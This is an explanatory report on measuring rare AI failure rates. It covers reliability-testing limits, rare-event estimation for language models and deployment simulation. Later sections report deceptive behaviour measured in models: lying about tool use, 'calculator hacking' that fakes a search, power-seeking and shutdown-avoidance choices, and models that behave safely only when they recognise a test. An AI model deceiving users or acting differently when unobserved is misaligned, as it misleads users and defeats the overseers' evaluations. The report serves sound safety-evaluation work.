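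One attempt by a skilled attacker can provide more evidence than one prompt from a fixed list. Suppose that an expert's attack campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign then multiplies the odds that the model is safe by 9. The same shift would take about 4,400 fixed prompts at a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. The campaign counts as one trial, even if the expert sent a hundred messages, because each message depended on the replies to earlier ones. The 90% figure also needs evidence. Kaur recommends trying the campaign on a model already known to be unsafe, and notes that almost no laboratory reports the result of such a check.

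Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, used a similar approach to predict how long software will keep working. If a program has run for t hours without failing, and the observer knew nothing about it beforehand, then

chance of a further s hours without failure = t ÷ (t + s)

Setting s equal to t gives one half. A program with 1,000 clean hours has a 50:50 chance of getting through the next 1,000.

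Under this formula, a coding agent that has completed 30,000 test sessions without a destructive action has a 50:50 chance of taking one in the next 30,000. At 10 million sessions a year, that is a little over a day of use. The chance of a whole year without a destructive action is about 0.3%.

An observer who already had good reason to trust the program can make a better prediction, but most of the confidence then comes from that earlier belief. Littlewood and Strigini show that someone who wants a 50:50 chance of a million hours without failure, but will test for only a thousand, must hold almost all of that belief before the test begins. A good record with similar products supports such a belief only modestly. By their formula, if a development method has succeeded ten times out of ten, the chance that it fails on the next product is still 1 in 12.

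### Tasks that take several steps

Some outcomes that worry AI developers would require an agent to complete a series of steps, such as setting up its own infrastructure and then acquiring resources. Agents rarely complete the whole series, so evaluators divide it into milestones, start the agent at each one and test whether it reaches the next. In 2024 Phuong and colleagues ran two of Google's Gemini 1.0 models ten times at each of four milestones. Neither model passed any milestone without guidance.

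In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) calculated how many attempts such a record can cover, counting each try at one milestone as an attempt. They required 97.5% confidence that an agent in real use would have at most a 1 in 100 chance of completing all four milestones. The record covers 169 attempts if a failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only 10 if the agent keeps its progress.

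Both figures are based on the 40 clean runs. An agent with an 8.8% chance of passing each milestone would still fail all 40 runs about 2.5% of the time, because (1 − 0.088)⁴⁰ is about 0.025. At this confidence level, the evaluators can't rule out that the agent is that capable.

If a failure erases all progress, the agent needs four passes in a row. Any particular run of four attempts has a 0.088⁴ chance of this, or about 6 in 100,000. B attempts contain B − 3 runs of four, so the chance that at least one of them is all passes is at most (B − 3) × 0.00006, which stays below 1% up to 169 attempts. A computer-assisted proof extends this limit to 185.

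If the agent keeps its progress, it needs only four passes in total, regardless of failures in between. An agent with an 8.8% chance of passing on each attempt gets four passes within 11 attempts slightly more than 1% of the time, so the record covers only 10 attempts. With 169 attempts, this agent would almost certainly finish.

Risk grows faster with repeated attempts if progress survives failure. For a task with k milestones, each with a small pass probability p, the chance of completion over B attempts is about B × pᵏ if failure erases progress and (B × p)ᵏ ÷ k! if it doesn't. With four milestones, doubling the attempts doubles the risk in the first case and multiplies it by 16 in the second. To keep the risk below 1 in 10,000 over a million attempts, evaluators would need about 1,200 clean runs in the first case and 16 million in the second. The number needed may be closer to 16 million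 for a coding agent that can leave files and notes for its next session.

These figures also hold only if the agent is no more likely to pass a milestone in real use than in the tests, whatever has happened earlier in the task. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues emphasize that the tests don't check this. A shared cause would make it false. Suppose an agent has an 8.8% chance of finding a method that works at every milestone, and can't pass any without it. In separate tests it passes each milestone 8.8% of the time, which looks the same as before. But its chance of completing all four in four attempts is 8.8%, rather than 6 in 100,000.

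### One in a billion

A direct test of the coding agent's estimated loss rate, 1 in a billion per session, would take 300 years of use. The tests in the other four rows of the table total fewer than 31,000, and multiplying their limits gives the same 1 in a billion. Splitting the claim into layers seems to reduce the testing needed by a factor of about 100,000.

The saving comes entirely from assuming that the layers fail independently. Bishop and Povyakalo showed that without this assumption, if a system fails only when every component fails, one can add together the clean tests of each component and apply the rule of three to the total. The permission check, monitor and backup had 29 + 299 + 299 = 627 clean tests. The chance that all three fail on the same destructive action could therefore be as high as 3/627, or about 0.0048, whereas multiplying the three layers' probabilities gives 0.00001.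 With 1,000 destructive actions a year, the higher figure allows nearly five serious losses a year instead of one per century.

This is a worst case, in which a single flaw defeats all three layers on exactly the same actions. The developer may have good reasons to think no such flaw exists, but the 627 tests don't provide one, because each test covered one layer alone.

Aviation faced this problem decades ago. Some aircraft computers had to have no more than a 1 in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that a computer just meeting this limit would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years, but stopping at the first failure would give only a very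 rough estimate of the failure rate.

Fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement doesn't help much either. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment in which removing six bugs cut a program's failure rate from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1%. If the trend continued, programmers would need to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing.

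Engineers hoped to get around this by having separate teams write three versions of a program and using the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million, and they fail independently, two or more will fail together on about 3 inputs in a trillion. At one input per second, the system would fail about once in 100 million hours. Butler and Finelli calculated that if the failures are not independent, the chance of failure in an hour could be anywhere from zero to about 1 in 100.

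A long test also cannot settle whether the versions fail independently. In another of their examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, so independence predicts a joint failure about 3 times in 10 billion hours. Suppose joint failures really happen once in 10 million hours, which would make that prediction roughly 300 times too low. A test lasting 100 years would still have about a 92% chance of recording no joint failures.

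Faster computers have since let engineers simulate far more test cases. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accepted this in a retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, but pointed out that the simulation may be inaccurate and the checking program may miss failures. They also objected to readers who credited them with a fixed limit, such as 1 failure in 10,000 demands, beyond which no claim is believable. The strongest believable claim depends on the system and on the evidence that people can collect about it.

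Random testing takes at least 1/p runs to gain confidence that a failure rate is below p, according to *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018). Showing a lower rate with the same number of runs requires getting more information from each run. Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, did this for ordinary programs by combining sampling with automated reasoning about the branches in the code, which took up to 100 times fewer runs than sampling alone. A language model's behavior is not written out in code branches, so its developers need other ways to locate rare failures.

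## Estimating failures too rare to sample directly

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same query can get a safe answer on one try and a harmful one on the next. A query's elicitation probability is the chance that a single answer to it shows the misbehavior. A test that samples one answer per query can hardly distinguish an elicitation probability of 1 in 5,000 from zero.

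Models occasionally give harmful answers to many requests that they seem to handle safely. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next word, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, 74.0% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Some of this rise may come from errors by the AI judge that classified the answers. A judge that wrongly flags 1 answer in 10,000 would flag 63% of the requests at least once even if the model never failed. But the judge can't have wrongly flagged much more than 1 in 50,000 of Olmo's answers, or it would have flagged more than 17.9% of the requests.

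A pass/fail record omits these small probabilities. One family of methods uses them to extrapolate to untested queries. Another deliberately oversamples failures, then corrects the estimate for the oversampling.

### Extending a line to more queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, took the first approach. Their method has four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each test query.
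2. Convert each p to a score, −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. A higher p gives a higher score.
3. Take the ten highest scores, and note what share of the test queries scored at least as high as each one.
4. Fit a straight line between the scores and the logarithms of those shares, then extend it to smaller shares.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many random draws tends toward one of three distributions. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel distribution, whose tail is a straight line on this kind of plot. They don't prove this assumption, but they support it with the fit to their data and an analogy to how models improve with more training.

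Suppose the riskiest 1 in 100 queries have an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 at least 10⁻⁴. With only these two points, the line gives:

| Riskiest share of queries | −log p | Score | Elicitation probability p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 13.8 | −2.63 | 0.000001 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.2 | −2.22 | 0.0001 |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 6.1 | −1.81 | 0.002 |
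| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 4.1 | −1.41 | 0.017 |

Each row adds the same amount to the score, which multiplies −log p by two thirds. The forecast is sensitive to small errors in the measured points. If the second probability were about a third as large, the forecast for 1 in 100,000 would fall almost sixfold, to 0.003.

Jones and colleagues use the line to forecast three quantities:

- Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n queries. For 100,000 queries, the example gives 0.017.
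- Behavior frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.1, the example gives about 1 query in 2.6 million. Despite the name, this is not a number of events per year.
- Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when each of n queries gets one answer. For 100,000 queries, the example gives about 12%.

Estimating a yearly frequency requires the average elicitation probability over all queries, which also determines the aggregate risk. In the example, this average is about 1.3 in a million, or 13 failures in 10 million queries. More than 90% of those failures would come from the riskiest 1 in 1,000 queries, and a test of 1,000 queries would contain only about one of these. The forecast therefore depends almost entirely on the part of the line that extends beyond the test data.

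### How the forecasts performed

The main tests covered Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both from before safety training. Another model wrote 100,000 requests for dangerous information about each of 19 chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues used small random samples of these requests to represent testing and larger ones to represent deployment. In most experiments they defined the failure as one specific sentence containing dangerous instructions, because they could compute its probability exactly without sampling any answers.

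The two headline figures, 86% and 72%, come from different tests. Forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. A set of 100,000 queries has room for only one test of that size, so each pairing of a substance with a model could supply only one independent trial. The 72% figure is for worst-query risk across a wider range of sizes, from tests of 100, 500 or 1,000 queries to deployments of 10,000 to 90,000.

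Across the wider range, the forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If the 72% covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000. For deployments of 10,000 queries, increasing the test size from 100 to 1,000 queries reduced the average error from 2.2 to 1.3 orders of magnitude.

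The method, which fits only the top ten scores, underestimated the risk 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to the scores of all the test queries, did so 72% of the time. Fitting only ten scores is noisy, but it stops the many safe queries from determining the shape of the tail that contains the dangerous ones.

Errors were much smaller in a more realistic experiment, in which Claude 3.5 Haiku answered each of 10,000 queries at least 100 times and any answer containing a key term counted. The average error for worst-query risk was 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5. This is partly because the probabilities were much closer to 1, which leaves less room for a large ratio between forecast and truth.

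Jones and colleagues also tried the method on misaligned actions. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet up to 100,000 system prompts, the instructions a developer writes for an application, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself. Their forecasts of how many system prompts would make it choose the bad option were off by a factor of about 11 on average. They acknowledge that a model's choice between two written options may not reflect what it would do in open-ended work.

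None of these tests extended the line by more than about a factor of 1,000. A developer who tests 1,000 sessions and expects 10 million a year would have to extend it by a factor of 10,000. The method also assumes that test queries come from the same source as real ones. The next section covers what happens when they don't.

### Steering toward failures and correcting for it

Importance sampling takes the second approach. The evaluator builds a version of the model that fails often, samples from it, and gives each output a weight that undoes the distortion:

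estimate = (1/n) × sum of P(x) ÷ Q(x) over the outputs x that are failures

Here n is the number of samples, P(x) is the chance that the original model produces output x, and Q(x) is the chance that the steered model does.

Suppose that on one prompt, the invented coding agent deletes a database in 1 of 100,000 runs. A steered version does so in half its runs, and each destructive output is 50,000 times more likely than before. Each failure therefore gets a weight of 1/50,000. About 500 of 1,000 steered runs will fail, which gives an estimated failure rate of 500 × (1/50,000) ÷ 1,000 = 1/100,000, the original agent's true rate. A thousand runs of the original agent would almost certainly contain no failures.

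*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tests methods for estimating how likely a language model is to produce a rare output. Wu and Hilton kept the model deterministic and varied the prompt. Each prompt was a string of independently drawn tokens (words or word fragments), such as random pieces of computer code, and the rare event was the model predicting one particular unlikely token next. They used tiny models of one, two and four layers, and ran 4.3 billion random prompts to find tokens with true probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 model calls per token.

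Importance sampling did best overall, but its estimate is zero if it finds no prompts that trigger the event. So Wu and Hilton also tried to estimate the probability without finding any. Their main method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, splits the model's internal activations on each prompt into two parts and combines the first part from one prompt with the second part from another. This turns n real prompts into n² artificial cases, some of which may produce the event. The method assumes that the two parts are independent, much as layer-of-protection analysis assumes that safeguards fail independently.

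Later work mostly fixes the prompt and lets the answer vary. Angell and colleagues steered a model toward harmful answers by comparing its internal activations on harmful and harmless examples and pushing the activations in the harmful direction. On their five models, importance sampling matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It could estimate probabilities near 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

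*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, September 2026) estimates the frequency of much rarer failures. The method retrains a copy of the model to fail, so it can start without any examples of the failure, but it does need a signal that tends to rise as the model gets closer to failing, such as the probability of a delete command. A penalty, whose strength adjusts during training, keeps the copy from drifting too far from the original.

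Tests of the method covered 319 events in two models, GPT-2 Small and the larger Gemma-2. Most events were the appearance of a chosen token anywhere in the output. For GPT-2 outputs of 50 tokens and events with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, about 1,100 samples were enough to bring 95% of estimates within a factor of ten of the true probability. Direct sampling would need about 92 million. Even including the computation used to train the copy, the method needed about 950 times less computation than direct sampling. With only 128 samples, 95% of estimates for events with probabilities below 10⁻⁷ were within a factor of about 15 of the true value.

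The method saved less computation when the event was more complicated. For one set of three words that could appear in any order, with a probability of about 4 in a million, it reduced computation by a factor of 11. For a more common set, which appeared in 0.7% of outputs, it needed almost 150 times as much computation as direct sampling because it had to train the copy.

### Reaching a rare failure in stages

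Multilevel splitting divides one rare event into a chain of more common ones. The evaluator draws 1,000 samples, scores how close each is to failure, and keeps the best tenth. The evaluator then replaces the rest with copies of these survivors and changes each copy at random, without letting its score fall below the cutoff for that tenth. These steps repeat until the samples reach failure. If that takes five rounds, the estimate is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) proposes a method of this kind, which chooses intermediate events of increasing severity as it runs.

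In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (July 2026), Parulekar and Liu applied splitting to Wu and Hilton's tiny models and rare tokens. Text is hard to change in small steps, so they changed the model's internal activations instead. On the rarest tokens, importance sampling over prompts often returned zero, while Quadratic Logit Decomposition overestimated the probabilities. Splitting's estimates were closer to the truth on average but more scattered, and some were far too low.

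The best method depends on how heavily each kind of error is penalized. When Parulekar and Liu penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, splitting beat Quadratic Logit Decomposition on two of the three models and roughly tied on the third. When they penalized underestimates heavily, the method that overestimates did best. A developer deciding whether to release a model may well prefer a method that overestimates, provided it does so reliably.

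Weighted-ensemble sampling, which chemists use to simulate rare molecular events, leaves the model unchanged but regroups its partly written answers at intervals, so that more computing goes to those that might turn harmful. Suppose 1,000 partly written answers each start with a weight of 0.001, and after a few words 10 of them look as if they might turn harmful. The evaluator copies those 10 until there are 500, which split the original total weight of 0.01, so each has a weight of 0.00002. The evaluator also keeps a random 500 of the other 990 answers, which split the remaining weight of 0.99. The original model then finishes all 1,000. If 5 of the 500 copies end in failure and none of the other answers do, the estimated failure rate is 5 × 0.00002, or 1 in 10,000.

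*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, by Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), applied this method to language models in October. They proved that the estimate is correct on average over many runs however the evaluator groups the answers, but the grouping determines how reliable a single run is. In a test with a small story-writing model, the probability of a toxic story was about 1.2 in 100,000. The best grouping used the model's internal activations early on and a toxicity score later, and it needed about half as many samples as direct sampling. Grouping by toxicity score alone took 2.6 times as many samples as direct sampling, and random grouping took more than five times as many.

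Even with the best grouping, a single run was not very informative. The average over 40 runs of 14,336 samples was within 5% of the reference value, but the standard deviation between runs was larger than the probability being estimated. The reference value was rough too, since it came from about 13 toxic stories in a million direct samples.

Liu and colleagues also tested their method on harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, where their best version came closer to the reference values than two steering methods, one of them by Angell and colleagues. But in the three categories they report in detail, the failure probabilities ranged from 0.25% to 3.8%, so direct sampling with the same budget of 1,024 answers would already have produced between 3 and 39 failures.

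Their weighted-ensemble method has a clear advantage when the definition of failure changes. In another story test, they lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, which made failures about six times more common. When the old samples were reused, Angell and colleagues' method gave an estimate 58% too low, because it had steered sampling toward failures under the old definition. The best versions of the weighted ensemble were off by 1% or 2%. Developers often revise a rubric after reading the first results, so being able to reuse samples could save a lot of repeated work.

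### When a method misses a whole group of failures

Suppose the coding agent can delete the database on the same prompt either by misreading the request (probability 1 in a million) or by running a faulty cleanup script (probability 9 in a million), so the true failure probability is 1 in 100,000. A steered version misreads the request in half its runs but executes the script in only 1 in 10 million.

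In 1,000 steered runs, about 500 will be misreadings, each with a weight of 0.000002, and almost certainly none will be faulty scripts. The estimate will then be 1 in a million, which is ten times too low. About once in 10,000 such experiments, a faulty script will appear with a weight of 90 and raise the estimate to 0.09, which is 9,000 times too high. The method is unbiased, since the average over all experiments equals the true rate, but nearly every developer who uses it once will get the low number.

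The usual warning sign doesn't appear either. Analysts check importance weights by calculating an effective sample size, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, which falls when a few large weights dominate. Here all 500 failures have the same weight, so the effective sample size is 500, the maximum. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this measure can stay high however badly the steered model undersamples failures it hasn't yet produced.

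They therefore recommend a steering signal that covers every route to the failure, even if it also covers many harmless outputs. For an agent that gains extra permissions and then deletes data, they suggest steering toward the delete command. Some effort is wasted on runs where the agent lacks the necessary permissions, but the evaluator can discard them. This signal would still miss an agent that destroys the data by overwriting it.

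Splitting can lose a route to failure in an early round. If misreadings score higher than faulty scripts at first, the survivors may all be misreadings, and every later copy will descend from them. Parulekar and Liu's method adds another source of error because it samples internal activations from a fitted approximation of how they vary. They traced some of their worst underestimates to a poor fit in the tails, which more sampling wouldn't correct. Some of the activations it samples may not correspond to any possible text. A weighted ensemble can miss answers that look ordinary until just before they fail, because the evaluator gives them few copies.

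Extrapolation has the same weakness across queries. In the earlier example, suppose that 1 query in 50,000 belongs to an unusual group, such as requests in a rare programming language, and that half the queries in this group fail. A test of 1,000 queries has a 98% chance of containing none of them. The line would still give a forecast of 13 failures in 10 million queries, but the unusual group alone would produce 100.

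Direct sampling is one way to check the estimate. By the rule of three, 300,000 ordinary runs without a failure would support an upper limit of 1 in 100,000 on the failure rate, but they couldn't confirm the lower estimate of 1 in a million. This check also requires the many runs that the method was meant to avoid.

For some events, finding the true value takes less computation. At every step, a language model calculates a probability for each possible next token. Yang and colleagues added up the target token's probability at each step of ordinary outputs, stopping if the token appeared. This gave precise reference values even for tokens that almost never appeared. The method works because the event is a single token, and no similar calculation is available for an event like "deleted a database without permission".

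For such events, a developer can steer the model in several ways and compare the failures each finds. If one steered version produces faulty scripts and another doesn't, the second estimate is incomplete. Even if they agree, they may miss the same failures. To check an extrapolation, the developer can hold back some test queries and see whether a line fitted to the rest predicts them. Jones and colleagues suggest revising the forecast as queries arrive from real use, which would gradually bring unusual groups into the data.

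### From one prompt to a year of use

These methods estimate different things, and only one of them forecasts a deployment directly:

| Work | What varies | What the estimate describes | How far the tests went |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wu and Hilton; Parulekar and Liu | The prompt | Share of artificial prompts that lead to one token | Probabilities down to 10⁻⁹ |
| Angell and colleagues | The answer | Failure probability on one prompt | About 10⁻⁴ |
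| Yang and colleagues | The answer | Failure probability on one prompt | About 10⁻⁹ |
| Liu and colleagues | The answer | Failure probability on one prompt | About 10⁻⁵ |
| Jones and colleagues | The prompt and the answer | Risk over many queries of the same kind | Up to about 1,000 times the test size |

An estimate for one prompt is a poor guide to the risk over a year of use. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, with no intent to attack the model, could change the probability of failure by several orders of magnitude. They therefore combined the two approaches, using importance sampling to measure the risk of each query and extreme value theory to forecast the average and worst risk on new queries. This requires much less sampling, but it has the weaknesses of both methods. If importance sampling misses a route to failure on every test query, the measured risks will be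 too low, and so will the forecast based on them.

Importance sampling also works less well for long sessions, because the weight of an output is the product of one ratio for every token. Suppose the steered and original models' probabilities typically differ by 10% at each token, in random directions. Over 50 tokens, the longest outputs that Yang and colleagues tested, the weights would typically vary by a factor of 2. Over 10,000 tokens, which a coding agent can easily write in one session, they would vary by a factor of about 22,000, so a handful of sessions would determine the estimate.

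## Whether test results carry over to deployment

A failure rate measured in tests applies to deployment only if the test cases resemble what users ask for and the model behaves the same way in tests as in deployment.

The first assumption matters because failures cluster in particular kinds of session. Suppose 1% of the invented coding agent's real sessions involve database maintenance, and the agent takes a destructive action in 1% of those and never in any other session. Its overall failure rate is then 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. A tester looking for failures might make maintenance 30% of the test sessions and would then measure 30 failures in 10,000. Another tester might include no maintenance and see no failures, however long the test ran. Reweighting the results to match real use would correct the first tester's estimate but not the second's, because the second tester has no data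 on maintenance sessions.

Developers can avoid much of this problem by taking their test cases from real use.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried this with conversations from ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. Their method, deployment simulation, has five steps:

1. Pick a user's message at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep the conversation up to and including that message, and discard the rest.
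2. Have the candidate model, the one awaiting release, write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody was tracking before.
4. Have a judge model grade every reply for each kind of misbehavior. The share of bad replies is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grading instructions to the new model's real conversations and compare.

The forecast is a rate per reply and covers only part of OpenAI's traffic. The researchers used conversations from people who let OpenAI train on their data, after automatically removing identifying details. They left out business accounts, developers' own applications, the coding agent Codex and any conversation with an attached file.

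The data covered about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and four releases: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The judge tracked 20 categories. Eleven were types of disallowed content, such as hate or help with violence, and most of the other nine were forms of deception, such as lying about the use of tools.

For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, Williams and colleagues made their forecasts after the fact. For GPT-5.4, they publicly registered predictions on March 6, 2026, before the release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new predictions on April 20, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The team therefore made its final forecasts without having seen the results, but not entirely before the release.

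### How accurate the forecasts were

The best-known result comes from Williams and colleagues, who compared deployment simulation with one of OpenAI's usual safety tests, a collection of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Deployment simulation correctly predicted in 92% of cases whether a category of disallowed content would become more or less common, compared with 54% for the usual test.

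Those percentages represent 12 correct predictions out of 13 for deployment simulation and 7 out of 13 for the difficult prompts. The 13 cases come from all three changes of model, and only four involve GPT-5.4. They include only cases in which the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, which nobody can know before release. Among the 14 smaller changes, deployment simulation predicted 8 correctly and the difficult prompts predicted 9. Three of the difficult prompts' six wrong predictions among the 13 cases concerned extremism, where the prompts produced no unsafe answers from any model and so predicted no change.

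A risk calculation needs the rate itself as well as its direction. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

| Category | Forecast | Previous model's rate | Actual rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 25.0 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 17.9 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 36.5 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 |
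| Emotional reliance | 10.6 | 12.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 |

Of the 20 forecasts, 11 were within a factor of 1.5 of the actual rate and 15 were within a factor of 2. They were far more accurate than the extrapolations in the previous section, which often missed by a factor of ten or more, although those concerned much rarer events. But all five forecasts that missed by more than a factor of 2 were too low, which is the dangerous kind of error for a safety decision. The largest error, a factor of 21, was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search.

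The previous model's rate is a strong baseline because it requires no new computation. Williams and colleagues preregistered the hypothesis that deployment simulation would beat it, but the data did not support that hypothesis. Deployment simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. A large gain on lying about tools almost exactly offset a large loss on fabricated facts. Reusing the old rate produced seven errors larger than a factor of 2, but the largest was only about a factor of 5.

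Deployment simulation came closer than the old rate to the actual rate in eight of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine that changed less. The old rate is hard to improve on as a forecast when little has changed, but it can't show that a new model is worse, which is what a developer most needs to know before release.

The registered comparison with the difficult prompts went better for deployment simulation, which was ahead in six of nine categories. If the two methods were equally good, a difference that large would arise by chance about 5% of the time. That probability was 0.6% before the researchers corrected errors in their inputs. They made the corrections after seeing the outcomes, so they say the result shouldn't count as confirmation.

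To find out why some forecasts failed, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. The users and the model were the same as in real use, so any difference had to come from the replay itself. Such differences accounted for most of the largest errors. They estimate that with a perfect replay, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the main cause was a difference between the software that ran the replays and the software that runs ChatGPT, which they have since fixed. If they are right, forecasts for later models should be noticeably better.

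The same judge graded both the forecasts and the outcomes, so misbehavior that it missed both times could not show up as an error.

### Rare failures and tool use

The study provides little evidence about very rare failures. The lowest real rate in the direction-of-change comparison was 0.1 per 100,000 replies, for extremism in GPT-5. In a study of 1.3 million conversations, that rate represents at most about one case.

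The registered limit for kinds of misbehavior that nobody had thought of was about 1 in 35,000. At that rate, the roughly 700,000 conversations sampled from GPT-5.4's real use should contain about 20 cases. The researchers assumed that their search would notice any new behavior with at least 10 cases, and it found no new behavior. The evidence for that assumption is weak. A search of replayed conversations would have revealed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, but the researchers checked this afterward, and calculator hacking was just one fairly common behavior.

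The coding agent's rate of 1 in 10,000 would be 10 per 100,000, well within the range that deployment simulation covered. But the agent is hard to simulate because it uses tools. Its next action depends on the files, servers and databases it finds, and a replay can't easily restore them to their state during the original session. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems instead could cause the damage that the developer wants to forecast.

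Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tools' responses, and tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees used Codex. The simulator could consult the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only network services. They then gave a third model a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and had it pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

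This is evidence that the simulations look realistic, at least to GPT-5.4, which did the judging, but it is weaker evidence that they predict failure rates. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4 on its own coding sessions, it misbehaved at rates similar to the real ones. Predicting a new model's rates is harder because the original session helps the simulator least when the new model takes a very different path, which is likely when it does something its predecessor never did. OpenAI has kept using the method, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a later model, includes forecasts from replayed Codex sessions.

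### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers can't replay private conversations, so Williams and colleagues also tried WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations. Volunteers contributed them in 2023 and 2024 in exchange for free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The researchers replayed 100,000 of these with each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less, they were right 63.9% of the time, while guessing would be right 50% of the time.

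An average error of 2.44 is surprisingly small for conversations that were two or three years old, and is good enough for many order-of-magnitude estimates in engineering. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the test to five models in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* and found that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11. But in the six categories most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools or misrepresenting finished work, the average error was about 37 times larger than in the others. A few extreme misses probably account for most of that gap, since only about one forecast in 20 was off by more than a factor of 11.

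About two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of only a greeting. To estimate the coding agent's failure rate, an outsider would instead need a public collection of long sessions with tool use.

### When clean tests prove nothing

Even perfectly representative test cases are not enough to predict a model's behavior in deployment if it behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. Researchers call this detection "test awareness". The change in behavior need not involve a plan to deceive, since the model may have learned to be more careful when a task looks like a test.

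Suppose the coding agent's developer thinks two hypotheses equally likely. Either the agent never takes a destructive action, or it takes one in 1 of every 10,000 sessions, but only when it believes that nobody is testing it. The developer runs 30,000 independent test sessions and sees no failures. How much this should reassure the developer depends on how often an agent of the second kind would recognize a test:

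| Share of tests recognized | Chance that the bad agent passes all 30,000 | Probability that the agent is safe, after a clean result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 5% | 95% |
| 50% | 22% | 82% |
| 90% | 74% | 57% |
| 99% | 97% | 51% |
| 100% | 100% | 50% |

In the last row, a clean result is certain under both hypotheses. The likelihood ratio is 1, so even 30 million clean tests shouldn't change the developer's opinion. In the row above, the bad agent fails in only 1 test session in a million, so the developer would need 3 million clean sessions to get the reassurance that 30,000 would give if the agent never recognized a test.

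Clean test results help rule out an agent that fails whether or not it thinks it is being watched. They can't distinguish a safe agent from one that behaves well only in tests, so the developer needs other evidence to tell which it has.

### How often models recognize tests

Williams and colleagues measured this for GPT-5.2 in three ways. They showed complete conversations to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each was a test. They searched the model's written reasoning for remarks that it was in an alignment test, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. They also looked for "metagaming", reasoning about how the people overseeing the model would judge its answer.

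| Measure | Real use | Replayed conversations | Conventional tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identified as a test when asked | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Mentioned being in an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84% to 76% |

The copy of GPT-5.2 mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to create a file called solution.py. Many of its mistakes about real conversations involved people who were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

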